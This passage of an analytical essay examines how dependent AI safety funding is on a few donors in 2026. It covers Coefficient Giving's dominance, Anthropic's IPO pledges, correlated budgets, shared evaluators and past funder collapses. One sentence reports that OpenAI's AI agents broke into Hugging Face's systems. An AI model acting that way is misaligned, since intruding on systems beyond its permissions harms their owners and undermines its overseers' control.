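Open Philanthropy wouldn't match gifts from anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel thought matching their gifts could make the funds more dependent on existing large donors.

By 21 December 2023, donors had used up the match for the Long-Term Future Fund, but had claimed only $1.3 million of the $3.5 million available to the EA Infrastructure Fund. EA Funds didn't expect them to claim the rest before the deadline. Unlike fixed grants of equal size, the match made the amount each fund received depend on its outside support, although it may also have rewarded the fund that was better known or already had more donors.

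EA Funds aimed to make the grants that looked most cost-effective by each fund's own worldview, not to hedge on behalf of the whole field. It did this even though managers within the Long-Term Future Fund disagreed about which approaches to alignment were promising. That is consistent with the argument for pluralism that each funder can follow its own judgement as long as other funders judge differently and have enough money to act on their views.

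## How independent the funders of AI safety are in 2026

The case for having many funders depends on them judging projects differently, and on one being able to lose its money without the others losing theirs. AI safety has at least a dozen funders in 2026, but Coefficient Giving is far larger than the rest, and several of the others owe much of their wealth to the same AI companies.

### What the main funders give and what they have promised

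A figure for AI safety giving may refer to money a funder has already granted, money it has promised, or shares it might sell years from now. The table lists these separately.

| Funder | Granted or recommended | Planned, pledged or tentatively offered |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, mostly with Good Ventures' money | $168 million in 2024 | Over $1 billion in 2026 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $34.3 million in 2025, some of it conditional on matching | $10 million for Lightcone Commons' first round |
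| Long-Term Future Fund | $12.2 million from January 2022 to April 2023 | About $2 million for the same round |
| OpenAI Foundation | $50 million to community nonprofits in 2026 | $25 billion for health and "AI resilience" |
| Anthropic's founders | – | 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | – | 5% of the company's shares, about $75 billion at the same price |
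| Alignment Project (UK) | First 60 grants | £27 million in total |
| Humanity AI | $18.1 million by May 2026 | $500 million over five years |

Coefficient Giving hedges more widely than the others, paying for both theoretical research (X) and experimental research (Y). *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders of new AI safety organisations, argues that the world isn't ready for transformative AI. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* asked researchers to prepare for the risk of misaligned systems in particular.

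Tallinn spends most of his money on aligning, controlling or otherwise shaping superintelligent AI, according to *Lightcone Commons*, but he has also supported longevity research and a campaign to give rivers legal rights. His total rose by about $15 million from the $19 million reported in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Most of the increase went through the group of recommenders concerned with freedom, which had directed $3.3 million in 2024.

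The Long-Term Future Fund funds AI work almost exclusively, mostly through small grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (*April 2023*, 2023) list 327 grants over 16 months, averaging about $37,000 each.

The two largest pools of promised money belong to people and institutions connected with AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and appoints the company's board. It made its $25 billion pledge in October 2025. The $50 million in the table went to 163 American nonprofits that provide local services, arts and journalism, according to the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), so little of it counts as AI safety funding.

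*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has promised 5% of its shares to a new fund, and that its seven founders have pledged to give away most of theirs. The fund may do little for AI safety. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), Anthropic plans to keep its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving, perhaps including help for workers whose jobs AI affects. The founders could have different priorities, but their pledges don't commit them to any cause.

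Governments provide much less money. The Alignment Project, a British government programme run by AISI, has £27 million. About a fifth of that (£5.6 million) comes from OpenAI, whose systems the research is meant to make safe.

*Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) reports that Humanity AI had announced less than 4% of its five-year pledge by May 2026. Its open call favours education, work and culture, and the coalition worries that ordinary people have no say in how companies build and use AI. This concern is closest to the model in which humans gradually lose influence, although Humanity AI doesn't describe its purpose that way. Its money and advisers are probably more independent of the AI companies than most funders' are, but it would be unlikely to rescue an alignment laboratory that lost its funding.

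The largest projections are for philanthropy as a whole. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Pollard cites a similar estimate of at least $37 billion from Nan Ransohoff of Stripe. If 2.5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive another $1 billion a year, as much as Coefficient Giving plans to commit in 2026.

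### The effective number of funders

A simple count treats a donor who gives $100,000 as equal to one who gives $10 million. The effective number of funders corrects for this:

effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s<sub>n</sub>*²)

where each *s* is one funder's share of the money. Five equal funders have an effective number of 5. If one of them gives 80% and the other four give 5% each, it falls to about 1.5.

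Habryka's July 2026 list for Lightcone Commons had eight funders, with tentative offers of $10 million, $5 million, $3 million, $2 million (from each of three funders), $200,000 and $100,000. The effective number of funders is 4.0. Caleb Parikh heads both the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and counting them as one funder lowers this to 3.8. The figure for the final grants may differ, because funders could change their offers until the round closed.

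The effective number doesn't measure how much money there is. If Tallinn had dropped out, the round would have lost 41% of its money, but the effective number would have risen to 4.4.

The field as a whole is more concentrated than this round. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic who has spent years mapping groups that call for strict AI regulation, published a tally in October 2026 in which Coefficient Giving accounts for about 71% of the money. In an earlier count, reported by Fortune (2025), Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors that included Dustin Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The 2026 tally combines money already spent with projected giving, and it depends on which groups Weiss-Blatt chose to include. If the 71% share is right, the effective number of funders is between 1.7, if one other funder gives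 all the rest, and 2.0, if many small ones do.

The funders' own figures also suggest that funding is highly concentrated. If Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion in 2026, everyone else would have to give at least $730 million, split among many small funders, to raise the effective number of funders to 3. Tallinn's recommendations for 2025 total less than 5% of that $730 million.

A better estimate could come from Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, but those sources are incomplete. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's 16-month report, 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish details of their grants, which totaled $1.41 million, more than a tenth of what it paid out. Two of the eight funders on Habryka's list are anonymous, and they offered about a fifth of the money.

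A database can also list more funders than there are separate sources of money. Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, funded a Survival and Flourishing Fund round in late 2023. Tallinn was also the main funder of Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Lightcone ran that year. Counting the two programmes as independent would have meant counting much of the same fortune twice.

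For a hedge, the effective number of funders in each area matters more than the number across the whole field. Resolution, the clearest example of X, started with a single funder, so its effective number was 1. Coefficient Giving's unconditional commitment protects Resolution for now, but no second funder has yet shown that it would take over.

### Funders whose money rises and falls together

Even equal funders give little protection if their budgets all fall at once. Suppose *n* funders give equal sums, and any two of their budgets have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if the budgets are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Their combined budget is then about as steady as that of

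*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent funders. Ten funders with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth only 1.8 independent ones. Recruiting more hardly helps, because the figure can't rise above 1/*r*, which is 2 in this case.

Variance is a standard measure of how much something fluctuates. The average of *n* unrelated budgets has 1/*n* the variance of a single budget. If the budgets have correlation *r*, the variance of their average falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of a single budget's. The formula gives the number of unrelated budgets whose average would have the same variance.

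Funders of unequal size need one more step. If *H* is the sum of their squared shares, they are worth 1 / (*H* + *r*(1 − *H*)) independent funders, assuming that their budgets fluctuate by similar percentages:

| Assumed correlation | Lightcone Commons' tentative list | Field in which one funder gives 71% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.7–2.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.5–1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | About 1.3 |

Nobody appears to have measured the correlation *r* for AI safety funders. But one funder is so dominant that even if *r* were zero, the field would have the equivalent of at most two independent funders.

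### Wealth from AI companies

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and raised more than $81 billion, a record. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of their money can have reached grantees yet. Anthropic matched some early employees' donations three to one, according to Olson, and about half of its staff take part in donation matching.

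This wealth could make the field look far less concentrated, but the founders' fortunes all depend on one company's share price. Suppose each of the seven founders gave AI safety $160 million a year, for a combined 1% of what they have pledged, and Coefficient Giving gave $1 billion. The effective number of funders would be 3.8 if the founders were counted separately and 2.0 if they were counted as one.

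In October 2026 Austin Chen of Manifund wrote a list of questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy, and about five people commented on it. One question was how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years (Chen 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). One commenter thought the chance was "not that low" and mentioned that Claude had put it at 10%. If five funders each had an independent 10% chance of such a loss, the chance of all five suffering it would be 1 in 100,000, but if they all held the same shares, it would be 10%.

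Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to Anthropic too. Tallinn led the company's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bass (2026) alleges in a post on X that Good Ventures' Anthropic shares grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion and make up most of the foundation's portfolio. Bass is a hostile critic who was arguing that Anthropic's evaluators depend on its success, so the exact figure needs better evidence. Even a much smaller holding would expose the field's largest funder to the same share price as the new donors.

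Stan similarly argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. After its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help investigate. Redwood relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

A crash might matter less than these figures suggest. One of Chen's commenters pointed out that funding may be worth much less if AI stalls, because the danger would be further off. AI shares are a kind of insurance for a funder with short timelines, since they do best when AI advances quickly, which is when that funder most wants money.

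But the insurance fails if share prices fall while AI keeps advancing. Chen mentions that a government could shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival. The founders' pledge would then lose most of its value without any reduction in the danger. An 80% fall in share prices generally would still leave the pledge worth about $22 billion, many times what the field spends now. The groups most at risk would be those that had hired staff expecting the money to keep growing.

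### Shared advisers

Donors with unrelated fortunes can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same people. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, together directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the correlation between any two people's errors were only 0.1, 30 of them would be equivalent to 7.7 independent judges, and 60 to 8.7. Doubling the workforce would help process applications, but it would add the equivalent of only about one independent judge.

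Some of these people also work for several funders. The seven evaluators Habryka named for Lightcone Commons' first round include Zvi Mowshowitz; Nate Soares, MIRI's president; Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder; and Parikh, who runs two of the funds that planned to contribute. Mowshowitz and Soares were also among Tallinn's recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Soares and another MIRI leader, Malo Bourgon, were two of the six members of that round's main group.

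A platform like this can increase independence if funders bring their own evaluators, or reduce it if they defer to the same ones. Habryka estimates that a funder who already trusts an evaluator could take part in two or three hours, whereas choosing projects directly takes about 50 hours, so funders have a strong incentive to defer. If the three largest funders on the July list each gave half their money to the same evaluator's choices, that person would direct $9 million, or 37% of the round, nearly as much as Tallinn's own 41% share.

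People also carry their views from one employer to the next. Hazell left Coefficient Giving to work on grantmaking strategy at the Astralis Foundation. Astralis and another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, have since offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, according to the foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. Someone with Hazell's experience can presumably help a newer funder avoid mistakes, but is also more likely than a newcomer to share a former employer's blind spots.

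Joe Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic connects a funder with an AI company. At Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities, including how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that the new job was to help design Claude's character. The move doesn't give Anthropic any control over grants, but it shows how small the pool is from which funders and AI companies both recruit.

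### Conflicts of interest

Owning AI shares could bias a funder's choice between rival models. If MIRI got its off switch and then a long halt, AI companies would probably lose much of their value. A funder that held their shares would pay for the campaign and then lose money on the shares if it succeeded. Research that makes current methods safer has no such cost, and might even raise the companies' value. Owning AI shares could therefore tilt several funders towards Y at once, even if each thought it was judging independently.

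There is some evidence against a strong bias. Tallinn let two leaders of MIRI advise on his giving, although he has a large financial interest in the companies MIRI wants to stop. The Center for AI Safety, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy, led a public statement about the risks Anthropic is taking and released it the day before the company's listing. More than 1,000 people have signed it. If Good Ventures' shares gave Anthropic the kind of control that Bass describes, it would be strange for a grantee to do this. But these cases involve people who were willing to speak out, and they don't show how many others never applied for money because they expected a refusal.

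The newsletter post *Who Funds the Watchdogs* criticizes SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how well AI companies manage risk, for having no published policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder and an observer on Anthropic's board, and an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its methods. Medical researchers in a similar position would have to disclose such conflicts. The post acknowledges that SaferAI has issued three downgrades, so the nonprofit doesn't simply flatter the companies. Disclosure wouldn't make SaferAI's funding more independent, but it would let other funders judge how much weight to give the ratings.

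Anthropic's new fund will have a more direct connection, because the company will own it outright. Olson reports that the fund will also be unable to pay for lobbying or political campaigns. Funders who favour policy work will therefore have to find much of their money elsewhere, however generous the fund is.

### The collapse of FTX

AI safety has already lost one funder suddenly. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, and by September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other work on the long-term future. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some grantees who had already been paid then had to worry that the bankruptcy estate would demand the money back.

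After FTX failed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered speculation grants. But Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments to work on long-term risks while it reconsidered its standard for grants. It was the funder best able to fill the gap, but its own resources had shrunk because shares in Meta, a main source of Moskovitz's fortune, lost almost two-thirds of their value that year. The two fortunes came from different industries, and FTX's failure didn't cause the fall in Meta's shares.

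The smaller funds couldn't make up the difference. Over the 16 months that included the collapse, the Long-Term Future Fund paid out about $760,000 a month on average. The Future Fund had been committing more than $20 million a month.

### Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024

In June 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would stop funding several areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. They included the possible sentience of digital minds, the welfare of wild animals, and the rationality community around LessWrong. Moskovitz said this was partly because these areas took up attention and put his reputation at risk. Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer use his money to fund this work, even if they still valued it.

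Replacements were easier to find than after FTX because the sums were smaller. Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Navigation Fund later ran a joint programme on digital sentience. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, appealed to the public for about $3 million at the end of 2024. These funders were useful because they didn't share Moskovitz's reasons for leaving, even if some of their money came from similar sources. A funder who leaves can also return in another form, and by July 2026 Moskovitz was on the list for Lightcone Commons' first round.

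A withdrawal from AI safety itself would be far harder for other funders to replace. If Coefficient Giving cancelled $1 billion of grants, other funders might want to replace $300–500 million, based on the earlier estimate of 0.3 to 0.5 for the offset fraction. That is roughly 9 to 15 times everything Tallinn recommended in 2025, and the existing independent funders don't have budgets that large. Anthropic's founders and staff might have enough money once they can sell their shares, unless the share price has fallen for the same reason that Coefficient Giving withdrew.
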